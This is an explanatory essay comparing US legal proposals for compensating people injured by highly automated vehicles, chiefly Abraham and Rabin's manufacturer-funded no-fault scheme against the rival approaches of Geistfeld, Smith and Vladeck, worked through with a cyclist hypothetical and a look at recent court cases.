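# Who should pay when automated vehicles injure people: the Abraham–Rabin no-fault proposal and its rivals

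## What did Abraham and Rabin propose, and how would it work?

Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER) is a proposed federal scheme for compensating the victims of self-driving vehicle accidents in the United States. The makers of the vehicles would finance a fund that pays for bodily injuries without anyone having to prove fault. In return, injured people would give up most of their right to sue. Law professors Kenneth S. Abraham of the University of Virginia and Robert L. Rabin of Stanford devised the scheme. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), they describe it in far more detail than is usual for a scheme that would start so far in the future, because they think nobody can judge a policy without knowing how it would work. In Stanford Law School's interview *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets* (2023), Rabin called the arguments for MER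 "theoretical for the time being".

### The law it would replace

According to the 2015 federal figures that Abraham and Rabin use, road accidents injure about 2.44 million Americans a year and kill nearly 40,000. The federal safety regulator links 94% of crashes to human choice or error, so road accident law is mostly about drivers. In most states, an injured person must prove that a driver was negligent, meaning the driver failed to take reasonable care, and the driver's liability insurer then pays. Twelve states have a no-fault system, in which people claim on their own insurance first and can sue only over serious losses.

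Suing the manufacturer is much rarer. Product liability holds a maker or seller responsible for harm caused by a defect, and American law recognises three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a warning chime that stays silent when it should sound. A design defect is a design that is unreasonably dangerous even when the product is built as intended. To prove one, the injured person usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design, which is a feasible, safer version that would have reduced or prevented the harm. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings.

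Strict liability is liability without proof of carelessness. Courts already apply it to manufacturing defects, even when the manufacturer's quality control was careful, but the injured person must still prove the defect. Workers' compensation, the model for MER, is a stricter form that doesn't require proof of a defect either. For about a century, American employers have paid for injuries at work regardless of blame, and their employees have given up suing them over those injuries. Abraham and Rabin concede that the system has flaws, but they see no real support for going back to lawsuits.

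MER would apply only to what Abraham and Rabin call highly automated vehicles, those at Levels 4 and 5 on the scale that SAE International, an engineering society, uses to grade automation. They call everything below Level 4 a conventional vehicle. At Level 0 a human does all the driving. A Level 1 system sometimes helps, and a Level 2 system does part of the driving while the human keeps watch. At Level 3 the system can watch the road itself in some conditions, but the human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle never needs a human to take over, though it drives itself only in certain places and conditions. A Level 5 vehicle can drive itself wherever and whenever a human could drive.

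When Abraham and Rabin wrote, not even Level 3 cars were on sale. But California approved round-the-clock paid robotaxi services in San Francisco in 2023, and Bode (2026), in *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*, describes Tesla's automated taxis in Austin.

### Why "defect" stops being useful

Suppose a Level 4 car, working exactly as its makers designed it, fails to detect a cyclist against a low sun and hits her. She has $300,000 in medical bills, $200,000 in lost wages and a permanent leg injury. Abraham and Rabin discuss a similar collision involving a Level 3 car, and they think the law of design defects starts to work poorly even in that case.

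The car had no driver who could have been negligent, it matched its design, and no warning would have helped her. Her remaining claim is for a design defect, so she must show that another feasible design would have detected her despite the glare. Abraham and Rabin accept that courts could in principle decide this, but they argue that doing so would be too expensive and resolve too little. Each side would hire experts to argue about the limits of engineering before judges and juries who are poorly placed to choose between them.

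The alternative design also becomes harder to identify. Abraham and Rabin expect the concept of an alternative design to lose its meaning as software becomes largely uniform across the industry, presumably because plaintiffs will no longer be able to point to a competitor's safer version. Machine learning also keeps revising the driving instructions using data from the road, so the plaintiff has to compare a design that keeps changing with a hypothetical one. The manufacturer may also claim the code as a trade secret.

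Automated cars record what they do, and Abraham and Rabin grant in a footnote that such records may help to identify causes. Rabin nonetheless told Stanford Law School in 2023 that deciding what went wrong would become more difficult. A log may show when the sensors lost the cyclist, but to win her lawsuit she has to prove that a better system was feasible, and the log can't show whether it was.

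Many states also let plaintiffs prove a defect under the consumer expectations test, which treats a product as defective if it is less safe than its ordinary users would expect. Courts tend not to apply this test to technically complex products. Abraham and Rabin argue that once software failures cause nearly all the remaining crashes, this limit would deny people compensation for no good reason.

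Abraham and Rabin's evidence that a no-fault system would save money is weaker than their language suggests. They cite studies from the research institute RAND, one of which found that legal fees took 45 cents of every dollar spent on car accident cases. Another, from 1991, estimated that a true no-fault system would cut transaction costs from 33% to 26%, a useful but modest reduction. These figures come from ordinary crashes between human drivers. Litigation over driving software could easily cost more, in which case the saving would be larger, but we can't tell that from the RAND figures.

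Abraham and Rabin would take nearly all of these claims out of court. Other scholars who saw the same difficulty would keep the claims in court. Mark Geistfeld would define "defect" using a measurable safety threshold, and David Vladeck would hold carmakers and their suppliers jointly liable without requiring a defect.

### When the scheme starts and what it covers

MER would need an act of Congress that overrides state law. Without one, some states would adopt it and others would keep negligence or their own no-fault rules, and those that adopted it might set different benefits. Carmakers sell the same vehicle with the same risks in every state, and Abraham and Rabin think that differences in state law bother manufacturers as much as the size of the liability does.

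The scheme would begin once about 25% of all registered vehicles are highly automated, a figure Abraham and Rabin call a placeholder. They would wait because, while automated vehicles are few, putting them under different rules from every other car would be unfair and politically awkward, and because early accidents will raise problems that nobody can foresee. In *The Future is Almost Here* (2019), a reply to the law professor Ryan Calo, they add that the delay leaves time to see which forms of transport develop. Until the threshold is reached, negligence and product liability would govern automated vehicles, so the cyclist would get nothing from MER if the car hit her this year. The wait may be long, since one forecast in their footnotes puts adoption of high automation by 2045 at 24.8% on conservative assumptions and 87.2% on optimistic ones.

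Abraham and Rabin leave out Level 3 vehicles because someone would have to decide after each crash whether the system or the human had been at fault, and they want to end that inquiry. Telling a Level 4 vehicle from a Level 3 one won't always be easy, since a single car can operate at different levels depending on which features are switched on. They considered letting manufacturers certify their own vehicles for the scheme but decided against it for now, because a company facing many lawsuits over one design might opt its later models in instead of redesigning them.

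Once MER is in effect, it covers bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of a highly automated vehicle. Occupants can claim, and so can pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and other bystanders. The phrase excludes injuries to people who step directly in front of a car or ride a bicycle into the back of one that is properly coming to a stop, though Abraham and Rabin expect such cases to be rare. The cyclist in the example did neither, so she can claim without alleging a defect.

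The scheme does not cover property damage. Abraham and Rabin would abolish the manufacturer's liability in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for that too, reasoning that most people can insure their own cars, garages and belongings.

MER also excludes injuries that the vehicle's owner negligently caused, for instance by skipping software updates, tampering with the code or neglecting maintenance, and crashes that result from an owner's modifications. Read literally, this means that a bystander hit by a badly maintained car could not claim under MER and would have to sue the owner instead. Abraham and Rabin expect owners to keep carrying liability insurance for such cases, and they presume that an injured person could still sue a ride-sharing or rental company that owns the car. The fund would have to prove the owner's negligence.

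MER is the exclusive remedy for every injury within its scope. Even if the brakes fail or the fuel system catches fire, the injured person has no product liability claim, including where current law would give her an easy one. Abraham and Rabin want this because a scheme limited to failures of automation would produce endless disputes about which crashes it covered. If worn brakes and slow software both contributed to a crash, for example, the parties would argue over which one caused it. A single fund that pays in either case makes it unnecessary to decide.

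The proposal would still allow two kinds of lawsuit. The first is a claim for punitive damages, which courts award to punish outrageous conduct. State law would continue to decide what punitive damages are available. Abraham and Rabin have in mind scandals such as Takata's airbags and General Motors' ignition switches. This exception would preserve some of the old litigation, since a plaintiff would have to prove what the company knew and did. The second is a claim against an outsider: a hacker, a vandal who drops something from an overpass, or a highway authority whose road design contributed to the crash, though government immunity may block a claim against the highway authority.

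### What the fund would pay

Abraham and Rabin propose these benefits as working assumptions. The last column applies them to the cyclist, supposing the 25% threshold has been passed.

| Loss | Rule under MER | The cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | No upper limit, with small deductibles and copayments | About $299,000 |
| Lost wages | Up to $1 million, indexed for inflation | $200,000 |
| Non-economic loss from permanent or long-term injury | Up to $500,000, according to a schedule | A scheduled sum for the leg |
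| Death | Up to $1 million to the heirs, by age and relationship | Does not apply |
| Property damage | None | Nothing for the bicycle |

The medical figure depends on Abraham and Rabin's example of cost-sharing, in which patients pay $25 per office visit and at most 10% of a hospital bill, under a low ceiling such as $1,000. Without the ceiling, 10% of $300,000 would be $30,000. Abraham and Rabin do not specify whether the ceiling covers all her treatment together or applies to each bill separately. If it covers everything, she pays about $1,000. If it applies to each bill, she could pay several times that.

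Her medical and wage benefits therefore come to roughly $499,000. Compensation for her leg could add up to $500,000, for a maximum of about $999,000. That payment can't be estimated more exactly because no schedule of amounts exists. Abraham and Rabin would base the schedule on the lump sums that state workers' compensation schemes pay for permanent disabilities, but make it substantially more generous.

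Abraham and Rabin acknowledge that a young, highly paid person with a disabling injury could lose far more than the $1 million wage cap, and that few Americans have private disability insurance that would make up the difference. But every buyer would pay for MER through the price of the vehicle, and people on low incomes are unlikely ever to lose $1 million in wages, so a higher cap would make them subsidise the rich. Abraham and Rabin therefore propose optional excess cover, up to perhaps $10 million, which a buyer could choose at the time of purchase to protect everyone with a claim against that vehicle. People without a vehicle could buy the cover from the fund.

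Cost-sharing was another compromise. Critics fault both workers' compensation and no-fault car insurance for failing to control medical spending, which is a reason to make patients pay a little. But any amount patients pay reduces what the manufacturer owes, and so weakens its reason to prevent the injury. For the same reason, MER would pay before health insurance, sick leave or workers' compensation. If the cyclist's health insurer has already paid her hospital bill, it could claim the money back.

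### Who pays in, and how a claim is made

The main reason to charge manufacturers, rather than have owners insure themselves, is that the owner of a highly automated vehicle doesn't drive it. A driver with a bad record pays more for insurance and might take more care as a result, but charging a passenger more doesn't change how the car behaves. The manufacturer chooses the design and can weigh the cost of another safety feature against the cost of the injuries it would prevent.

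Owners' insurance premiums could in theory influence vehicle design, but only if insurers charged less for safer models, buyers asked about premiums and chose accordingly, and manufacturers worked out how much of a change in sales was due to insurance. Abraham and Rabin accept that this might happen, but they think billing manufacturers directly would influence design more effectively.

Manufacturers would also pay for accidents that nobody can yet prevent, which would give them a reason to look for ways to do so. Suppose two cars exchange data to avoid collisions, and one car's system fails. The other car's manufacturer would still be responsible for injuries to that car's occupants, even though its equipment worked, so it would have a reason to design cars that can handle other companies' failures. The price of each vehicle would come to include the cost of its accidents, which should keep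 the number of vehicles on the road from growing beyond what is worthwhile.

Abraham and Rabin apply this reasoning even to the "trolley problem", in which a programmer must choose between endangering the vehicle's occupants and endangering people outside it. The manufacturer would pay for the consequences of whatever choice it programs, and regulators could step in if that choice is unacceptable.

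Abraham and Rabin think the cost would not slow the technology down, because the potential profits are huge and payments to a fund are more predictable than lawsuits. They give no numbers to support this forecast.

At first, each manufacturer's payment would depend on its annual market share. Once there was enough data, the fund would move to experience rating and charge each company according to how often its vehicles led to payouts and how large those payouts were. Much of the safety argument depends on this second stage, because under the market-share formula a company that halves its injuries while selling the same number of cars pays no less.

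Makers of component parts would pay nothing into the fund and would be immune from ordinary tort suits. Still, in *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Bloomberg Law, 2018), a summary of their plan, Abraham and Rabin expect carmakers to recover money from these suppliers through indemnity clauses in their contracts. According to the reply to Calo, if Google or Uber became the dominant maker of automated vehicles, that company would pay the assessments in place of a traditional carmaker.

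The cyclist would get the insurer's details from the car's owner, much as drivers exchange them now, and send her claim to that company. The insurer would forward the claim and its documents to the fund, which would pay in full, pay in part or refuse. The insurer would earn a commission whatever the outcome. Federal flood insurance works in a similar way, with private companies handling claims while the government bears the risk. The fund would be a small agency, most likely inside the Department of Transportation.

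If the fund rejected an injured person's claim or paid only part of it, an official acting as an administrative law judge would decide the claim afresh, using only the written documents where possible. The claimant could then appeal to a federal district court, which could overturn the decision only if it was arbitrary, capricious, or contrary to law. Abraham and Rabin foresee no constitutional problem with deciding claims without a jury, citing a 1917 Supreme Court decision that upheld New York's workers' compensation law.

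### Accidents with conventional vehicles

Automated vehicles would share the road with conventional cars driven by people for decades. If the cyclist had been driving a conventional car when the automated vehicle failed to detect her, her legal position would be much less settled. Abraham and Rabin set out three options for people in conventional vehicles.

One option is to let them keep their present rights to sue. This is the least disruptive choice, but most such suits would have to allege a defect in the automated vehicle, and MER is meant to eliminate those cases.

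Another option is to let people in conventional cars claim from MER, which would give manufacturers a reason to build vehicles that avoid human drivers, including bad ones. One objection is that these people would have paid nothing towards the scheme. But neither would the pedestrians it covers, and a temporary tax credit could compensate buyers of automated vehicles for the extra cost. People in conventional cars might also object that they never agreed to give up their right to sue, but Abraham and Rabin think guaranteed payment without proof of a defect is a generous exchange. They are more troubled that drunk and distracted drivers would collect from a manufacturer after helping to cause the crash. They call this concern powerful and suggest excluding egregious cases in which the automated vehicle played only a minimal part.

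The remaining option would require owners of conventional vehicles to buy no-fault insurance with the same benefits as MER. They would pay for their own protection, and manufacturers would lose the incentive to protect them. Some owners would also go uninsured. About 13% of American drivers had no liability insurance in 2015, although state laws require it.

The 2019 article leaves the choice open. In the Bloomberg Law summary, the professors say they would prefer either no-fault option to keeping tort.

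They are firmer about the reverse case, in which a careless human driver injures someone riding in an automated vehicle. The passenger would claim from MER and could not sue the driver. If Congress rejected that, they would let the passenger sue only for losses beyond what MER had paid.

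## Could existing product liability law do the job?

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that courts could keep handling these cases if they stopped asking what went wrong in each crash. Pankey, in *Where Tech Meets Tort* (2023), largely endorses the plan but doubts that federal regulators will adopt it soon.

### One driver for the whole fleet

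Human drivers differ, so a court deciding whether one was careless has to look at what that person did. The cars in an automated fleet all run the same operating system, which Geistfeld treats as a single driver with thousands of cars and millions of miles of experience. One crash is weak evidence about such a driver, so he would have courts judge the design by the fleet's overall record, whatever the circumstances of the crash, as long as the system was functioning properly at the time.

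A manufacturer would meet its duty to design a reasonably safe system if testing before sale showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It would also have to warn buyers that even a safe car sometimes crashes. Geistfeld would let it meet this second duty by showing buyers the annual premium for insuring the car, which insurers can work out from the fleet data.

He argues that both rules follow from doctrines that most states already accept. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) would make each rule a federal regulation so that it also applied in the remaining states. Complying with the regulations would satisfy state law in most states, and the regulations would override state law in the rest.

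Geistfeld's plan is shakiest where it relies on federal regulations to block lawsuits. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, explains why in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), written after a Senate hearing on self-driving cars. Under the federal vehicle safety law of 1966, a manufacturer can be liable for an injury even if its product met every federal standard. The Supreme Court nonetheless blocked a suit over a missing airbag because the standard had let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. In a later case, the standard let carmakers choose between lap belts and lap-and-shoulder belts, but the Court allowed the suit. Geistfeld needs courts to treat his regulations like the airbag standard, and they might not. He also needs NHTSA to write the regulations, and Smith describes recent staff cuts to its automated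 driving team as devastating.

Even with both regulations in force, manufacturers would still face several kinds of claim:

- If the hardware fails or the operating system contains a programming error, the manufacturer is strictly liable.
- If a hacker causes the malfunction, strict liability applies again, though Geistfeld qualifies it.
- If the manufacturer fails to take reasonable design steps, or give adequate warnings, to make sure the car is deployed safely, the injured person has an ordinary product liability claim.
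- If the design doesn't treat bystanders and customers equally, the claim is for negligence.
- If the manufacturer breaches either regulation, the breach itself counts as negligence.

### What the cyclist would get

If the car that failed to detect the cyclist in the low sun belongs to a fleet that passed the test, and its buyer was shown the premium, the manufacturer probably owes the cyclist nothing. She can't claim for a malfunction because the car worked as its makers intended, and the fleet's record defeats her design claim. She has no warning claim either, because the warning was meant for the car's buyer. MER, once in force, would pay her between about $499,000 and $999,000.

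Her lawyer would look for a way around the threshold. He might claim unsafe deployment, arguing that the manufacturer should have kept its cars off the road in strong glare. If the software accepted more risk to cyclists than to passengers, she could sue for negligence.

Geistfeld's plan depends heavily on whether a system malfunctioned or functioned properly but still crashed, because a malfunction brings strict liability and a crash without one may bring no liability at all. A plaintiff's most tempting argument would therefore be that missing a cyclist is a programming error. The distinction is clear when a programmer has mistyped a number, but much less clear when a system that learned from examples to recognise cyclists fails on an unusual one, since it broke no rule that anyone wrote. Experts would end up testifying about what counts as a malfunction, which would bring back some of the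 expert testimony that the fleet test was supposed to eliminate.

### Is twice as safe safe enough?

Abraham and Rabin object that the threshold is too easy to meet. Suppose conventional cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and a feasible automated design would have 15. If a manufacturer's automated cars have 45, they are more than twice as safe as human drivers, so the manufacturer escapes design liability even though the better design would have prevented 30 of those crashes. Ordinary design law would at least let the victims point to that better design.

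Geistfeld replies that the comparison with conventional cars is transitional. While most people still drive themselves, a car that halves the danger is a large improvement on what it replaces, and fear of liability could delay it. This reply weakens the objection because Abraham and Rabin's own plan leaves injured people to existing law until about a quarter of registered vehicles are highly automated. In principle, a country could use Geistfeld's rule first and MER afterwards.

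How long the transition should last is a separate question, and the fleet data suggest that the threshold is already out of date. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in six American metropolitan areas. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Commerce Committee, its chief safety officer, Peña (2026), says its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human at the wheel. He reports that their rate of crashes causing injury was a fifth that of human drivers in the same cities, on the same types of road. The rate was a tenth for crashes causing serious injury or death, and a twelfth for crashes that injured pedestrians. A separate analysis with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering the first 25 million miles, estimated that bodily injury claims were 92% lower.

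Waymo therefore clears Geistfeld's threshold easily on injuries. Its record also makes Abraham and Rabin's hypothetical close to a real case. For every 100 injury crashes human drivers cause, Waymo's cars have about 20. A competitor with 45 would injure people more than twice as often as a service already open to the public in San Francisco, yet Geistfeld's rule would still protect the competitor from design claims.

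Such evidence would also be hard to gather "premarket", since Waymo collected much of it while carrying paying passengers. Smith estimated in 2017 that a statistical comparison with human driving could take hundreds of millions of miles, and probably far more. Deaths are rarer than injuries. At the national rate of about 35,000 deaths in three trillion miles, ordinary drivers would be involved in only about two over the distance Waymo has driven. That is too few to show that a fleet had halved the death rate, let alone to show it before launch.

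An average can also hide a particular weakness. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes Waymo's 2026 recall of 3,871 vehicles after reports that some had driven into closed freeway construction zones. The 13 reported incidents caused no crashes or injuries, but they illustrate how a whole fleet running the same driving software can share the same flaw. Koopman and Widen, a safety engineer and a law professor, argue that an automated vehicle should meet several conditions besides lowering overall risk, including not shifting risk onto vulnerable people.

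Families for Safe Streets, founded by people whose loved ones had been killed or seriously injured in traffic crashes, proposed a stricter rule in June 2026. As Streetsblog SF's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) explains, automated vehicles would have to be ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no less safe than them in any set of conditions in which the vehicles operate. According to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, they would have to meet this standard before full-scale commercial deployment. Waymo would meet the first requirement if regulators counted serious injuries, but not if they counted all injury crashes. The second requirement matters more to the cyclist, because if regulators treated low sun as a separate condition, a fleet that saw cyclists less well than people do in that light would fail, however good its average.

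Geistfeld's threshold looks reasonable as a test for letting a new kind of car onto the road, but it is much harder to defend as permanent protection against lawsuits. Once a manufacturer has met it, design claims give the company no further reason to improve. The disclosed premium is supposed to provide that incentive, since a safer car should cost less to insure, but this assumes that buyers compare premiums. Waymo owns its cars and sells rides, so its passengers have no car to insure.

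### A bigger slice of a smaller pie

Smith doubts that courts would accept fleet data as an answer. In *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017), he predicts that design cases will continue to focus on the individual crash. An injured person would try to show that a human driver or a comparable automated system would have done better in the same circumstances. Thousands of injuries prevented elsewhere would generally be irrelevant. The safer alternative may also look very cheap to a jury if it takes only a few lines of code.

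This approach could place a heavy burden on manufacturers. Smith imagines a careless driver who runs a stop sign and hits an automated car that has the right of way. Nobody would blame a human driving the second car, but a jury might expect an automated car to notice that the other driver wasn't slowing down and take evasive action. The manufacturer could then have to pay some or even all of the damages.

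Even so, Smith concludes that present law is probably compatible with automated driving. Companies will pay for a larger share of crashes because their software makes the driving decisions, but there should be fewer crashes overall, which he calls "a bigger slice of a smaller pie". Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* similarly found in 2014 that existing tort and contract law was well equipped for these cases, with a few narrow exceptions.

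To estimate how much companies might pay, Smith assumes that every vehicle and every trip in the country is automated. He calls this "pure fantasy", but it makes the sums comparable with today's statistics. He puts the yearly cost of crashes without automation at $975 billion, including pain and lost quality of life as well as bills and wages. He assumes companies would pay 54% of this, the share of purely economic crash costs that insurers cover now. That comes to about $527 billion a year, which would add $30,000 to the price of each of 17.5 million new cars, or 17 cents to the cost of each of 3.15 trillion miles driven. The table shows how these figures fall as automated driving reduces the cost of crashes.

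| How the company charges | No reduction | 20% lower | 50% lower | 80% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale, per new car | $30,000 | $24,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| Five-year lease, per year | $7,000 | $5,500 | $3,500 | $1,400 |
| Subscription, per year | $2,000 | $1,600 | $1,000 | $400 |
| Rides, per mile | 17 cents | 13 cents | 8 cents | 3 cents |

Smith describes these as order-of-magnitude estimates and the 54% as essentially arbitrary. If companies paid that share of economic costs alone, every figure would be about a third as large.

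He also uses the table to argue for selling rides rather than cars. A company that sells cars has to recover the cost of crashes involving all the cars it has already put on the road from the few people who buy a new car that year. A company that sells rides can charge for the risk of each mile as it is driven, and change the price as it learns how often its cars crash and what the claims cost. Eight cents is a small part of the $1.13 a mile that Smith gives for a typical Uber ride in Atlanta, about 85 cents of which goes to the driver. Fuel costs have moved between 8 and 18 cents a mile since 1990 with little effect on how much Americans drive.

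Smith labelled the 80% column "exceptional". Waymo, which sells more than 400,000 rides a week, now matches it with an 80% reduction in injury crashes, at least in the cities where it operates. After subtracting what motorists already spend on liability insurance, Smith found that rides in this column would cost about a cent a mile less than under the present system.

He keeps legal expenses at 1.3% of total crash costs, which assumes that suing over software would cost no more than suing a careless driver. Abraham and Rabin question that assumption, but relaxing it doesn't overturn his result. With crash costs halved, a tenfold rise in legal expenses would add roughly two cents a mile, which the industry could afford.

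It is less certain that injured people could rely on product liability law, and here Smith's own evidence supports Abraham and Rabin. In the American verdicts he compares from 2006 to 2015, defendants won 35% of motor vehicle negligence cases and 53% of product liability cases. The median award to a winning plaintiff was $30,000 in the negligence cases and $2 million in the product cases. The gap is probably partly because few lawyers will take on a carmaker over a modest injury. If those patterns hold, Smith expects people to sue mainly over serious injuries, to win less often and to receive somewhat more when they win. Someone with a broken wrist, who would now claim on a driver's insurance, might find that suing costs more than the claim is worth.

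Existing product liability law may not work out that badly for injured people. A company can usually pay a large judgment, which many drivers can't. Smith also suggests that some developers will compensate people quickly when their product has clearly failed, and may work with insurers to keep such claims out of court. Volvo, Google and Daimler had all said by 2015 that they would accept liability for their systems, though Smith points out that this did little more than acknowledge existing law. A company that promises to pay when it is at fault can still deny that it was at fault in a particular case.

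### What the courts have done so far

The largest recent verdict concerns driver assistance, so it is only indirect evidence about Level 4 cars. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot ran a stop sign and hit two people, killing one of them. In August 2025 the jury in the resulting case, Benavides v. Tesla, awarded $243 million against the company, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

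Geistfeld argued that driver assistance raises no fundamentally new liability issues, because a human is still behind the wheel. Pankey agreed, and treated Joshua Brown's death in 2016 as a straightforward case of driver negligence. Brown's Tesla was on Autopilot when it hit a truck's trailer. During the 37-minute trip, he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds and received seven warnings. The later Benavides verdict suggests that a driver's carelessness doesn't necessarily free the manufacturer from liability. It also supports relying on existing law, since the jury reached it without any new statute.

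The case was difficult to bring, however. According to Smith's answers to the senators, Tesla insisted for years that it didn't have key data about the crash, and acknowledged having them on its servers only after an independent expert had recovered them from the car. The victims could sue only because they weren't Tesla customers, whose contracts required private arbitration. A cyclist could also sue, but a robotaxi passenger may be unable to if the company's terms of service require arbitration. Under the Supreme Court's reading of federal law, the states can do little about such terms.

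Cases involving automated driving itself have resolved fewer legal questions. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had allegedly been streaming a television show. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had just struck, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise showed regulators video of the first collision without mentioning the dragging. It later paid a criminal fine and settled with the pedestrian on confidential terms. None of these cases produced a verdict on the design of a Level 4 car.

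Incidents like these explain why Smith now emphasizes the companies' character. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) argues that the company deploying an automated vehicle is its driver, and that the best available guide to the vehicle's safety is the company's trustworthiness. He expects a trustworthy company to be candid about its failures and to remedy harm promptly, without forcing victims into arbitration or buying their silence. He also wants to keep state juries, which he credits with pushing manufacturers to adopt new safety technology when federal standards fall behind.

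Considering a company's trustworthiness may help a regulator decide whether to allow its vehicles on the road. It does less for someone injured by a company that proves untrustworthy, because her case depends on evidence the company holds. Under MER, she would depend less on that evidence, since she would need to show only that the vehicle's operation injured her.

Under existing law, the cyclist would have a claim worth bringing, which she would not have under Geistfeld's rule. Her injuries are serious enough to interest a lawyer. She would argue that an attentive human would have seen her despite the sun, or that a competitor's sensors would have. If the glare would have blinded a person too, she would need the sensor argument and experts to support it. Judging by past verdicts, her chances at trial would be slightly below even, although most cases settle first. No schedule would limit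 what a jury could award for her leg, but her lawyer's fee would come out of the award.

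## Would strict liability in the courts be enough, without a fund?

In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), the Georgetown law professor David Vladeck agrees with Smith that ordinary product liability can handle most accidents involving driverless cars. For the few that nobody can trace to a defect or a human mistake, he would have courts impose strict liability, which would require neither a fund nor an act of Congress.

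### Which accidents need a new rule

Vladeck tests existing law on Arnold v. Reuther (1957). Mrs. Arnold hurried across a New Orleans street without looking, and Mr. Reuther's car hit her. She lost her suit because the court thought no human driver could have reacted in time. Vladeck replaces Reuther with a driverless car, and expects courts to judge the car against other driverless cars and its maker's specifications rather than against a human driver.

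Suppose the industry standard is to avoid anything a car detects 12 feet away. If a car detected Mrs. Arnold at 15 feet and hit her anyway, she would probably win, because cars on the market already do better at a reasonable cost. Now suppose the standard is 15 feet and the car detected her only at 12. She would need an engineer to testify that a shorter stopping distance was feasible and an economist to testify that it was worth the money, and she might still lose.

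When a failure is frequent and follows a pattern, a court can sometimes infer a defect from the accidents themselves, even if nobody finds the cause. Toyota received about 60,000 complaints of sudden acceleration, and engineers couldn't identify the cause. An Oklahoma jury still awarded $3 million in 2013, and Toyota then moved to settle about 400 other injury cases.

Vladeck's new rule is for failures that are both rare and unexplained. In his example, Mrs. Arnold again runs in front of a driverless car, which is programmed to avoid hitting a human at all costs. It could steer into a brick wall or brake hard. Instead it brakes gently and hits her. Vladeck thinks she would struggle to win under current law. The hardware worked, so he rules out a manufacturing defect, and a jury might find the gentle braking sensible because it protected the passengers.

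Vladeck's example is less clear than he needs it to be. A car that violates its basic instruction has arguably departed from its design, which would make this a manufacturing defect. Geistfeld might call it a programming error, for which the maker would be strictly liable anyway. Vladeck also concedes that truly inexplicable accidents may never occur.

Vladeck argues for strict liability on the grounds that it is unfair to leave the loss with someone who did nothing wrong, and that the companies can absorb it or spread it through their prices. He can't use the traditional argument, that the activity is unusually dangerous, because he expects driverless cars to be safer than the cars they replace. He would also rather spend money on injured people than on experts arguing about accidents that nobody can explain. And he expects predictable liability to encourage innovation more than an uncertain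 search for fault would.

Most of these reasons apply equally well to accidents that do have an explanation. That may be why Abraham and Rabin describe his proposal as strict liability for all injuries related to highly automated vehicles, but his text limits the rule to "this select group of cases", in which blaming the car's manufacture or design would be unreasonable. Near the end he also mentions, without elaborating, cases where assigning fault is "impracticable", a word that a generous court could stretch to cover any claim too expensive to prove.

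### Making suppliers share the bill

Vladeck would divide responsibility through "common enterprise" liability, which he adapts from consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission uses it against related companies that commit fraud together. Each is liable for the whole sum, so a victim can collect from any of them. Courts normally look for signs that the companies are really one business, such as common control, shared officers or mixed funds. Vladeck would require only that they worked towards the same end, in this case building a driverless car, even if none of them did anything wrong. The carmaker, the sensor company and the software company would in effect jointly insure the people their car injures.

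He worries that the carmaker would otherwise pay alone. Other companies may supply the sensors, computers and driving software, and he thinks these may be the parts most prone to undetectable failure. A carmaker that has compensated a victim can normally recover money from a supplier only with evidence that the supplier's part was defective. An unexplained accident provides no such evidence, so the supplier pays nothing and has less reason to improve the part.

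Abraham and Rabin think this worry is exaggerated. A carmaker can estimate how often a part will contribute to accidents and write the supplier's share of the cost into the supply contract. A tire company, for instance, could agree to pay part of the carmaker's assessments or accept a lower price for its tires. Such a clause doesn't have to depend on what caused a particular crash, so it avoids the problem of proof.

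They probably have the stronger argument, at least where the carmaker can bargain with its supplier. A small carmaker that buys its whole driving system from one dominant company may have to accept that company's terms, and joint liability would then give the supplier a stronger reason to be careful. Joint liability also protects victims when a carmaker goes bankrupt, though a well-financed fund could do the same.

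Vladeck also suggests that the law could treat the car itself as a person, much as it treats a corporation. An injured person would sue the car, which would hold its own insurance policy. If the policy lapsed, a switch might disable the car.

### A court or a fund

Both proposals make companies pay without proof of fault, and both aim to save legal costs and make liability more predictable. They differ in how many accidents they cover and in almost everything about how a claim works.

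| | Vladeck's rule | MER |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents covered | Those nobody can trace to a defect or human mistake | Nearly all bodily injuries from the vehicle's operation |
| Who decides | Courts | A federal fund, with appeals |
| Who pays | Carmaker and suppliers, jointly | Carmakers, who may recover from suppliers by contract |
| Compensation | Ordinary damages, including for property | Set benefits for bodily injury only |
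| How it starts | Courts adopt it | Congress enacts it, and it begins at about 25% of vehicles |

Vladeck rejects no-fault in a footnote, saying it didn't work as its supporters in the 1970s and 1980s had envisioned. They had expected it to make car insurance cheaper by reducing litigation. Abraham and Rabin answer that those schemes were little like theirs and dealt with accidents for which drivers were responsible. Their answer is good on safety incentives, because MER would charge the company that designs the driving system, but weaker on costs, because an injury costs the same to treat whether a person or a computer was driving.

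Vladeck's opposition isn't very firm. He expects driverless cars to revive interest in no-fault insurance, and he lists the federal fund for children injured by vaccines as similar to his own plan.

The bigger difficulty with Vladeck's rule is deciding which accidents count as unexplained. To get strict liability, a victim may have to rule out every plausible defect, which could take as many experts as proving one. The carmaker would owe nothing if a known limit of a reasonable design explained the crash, so it would argue that one did. Much of the litigation Vladeck wants to avoid would therefore continue.

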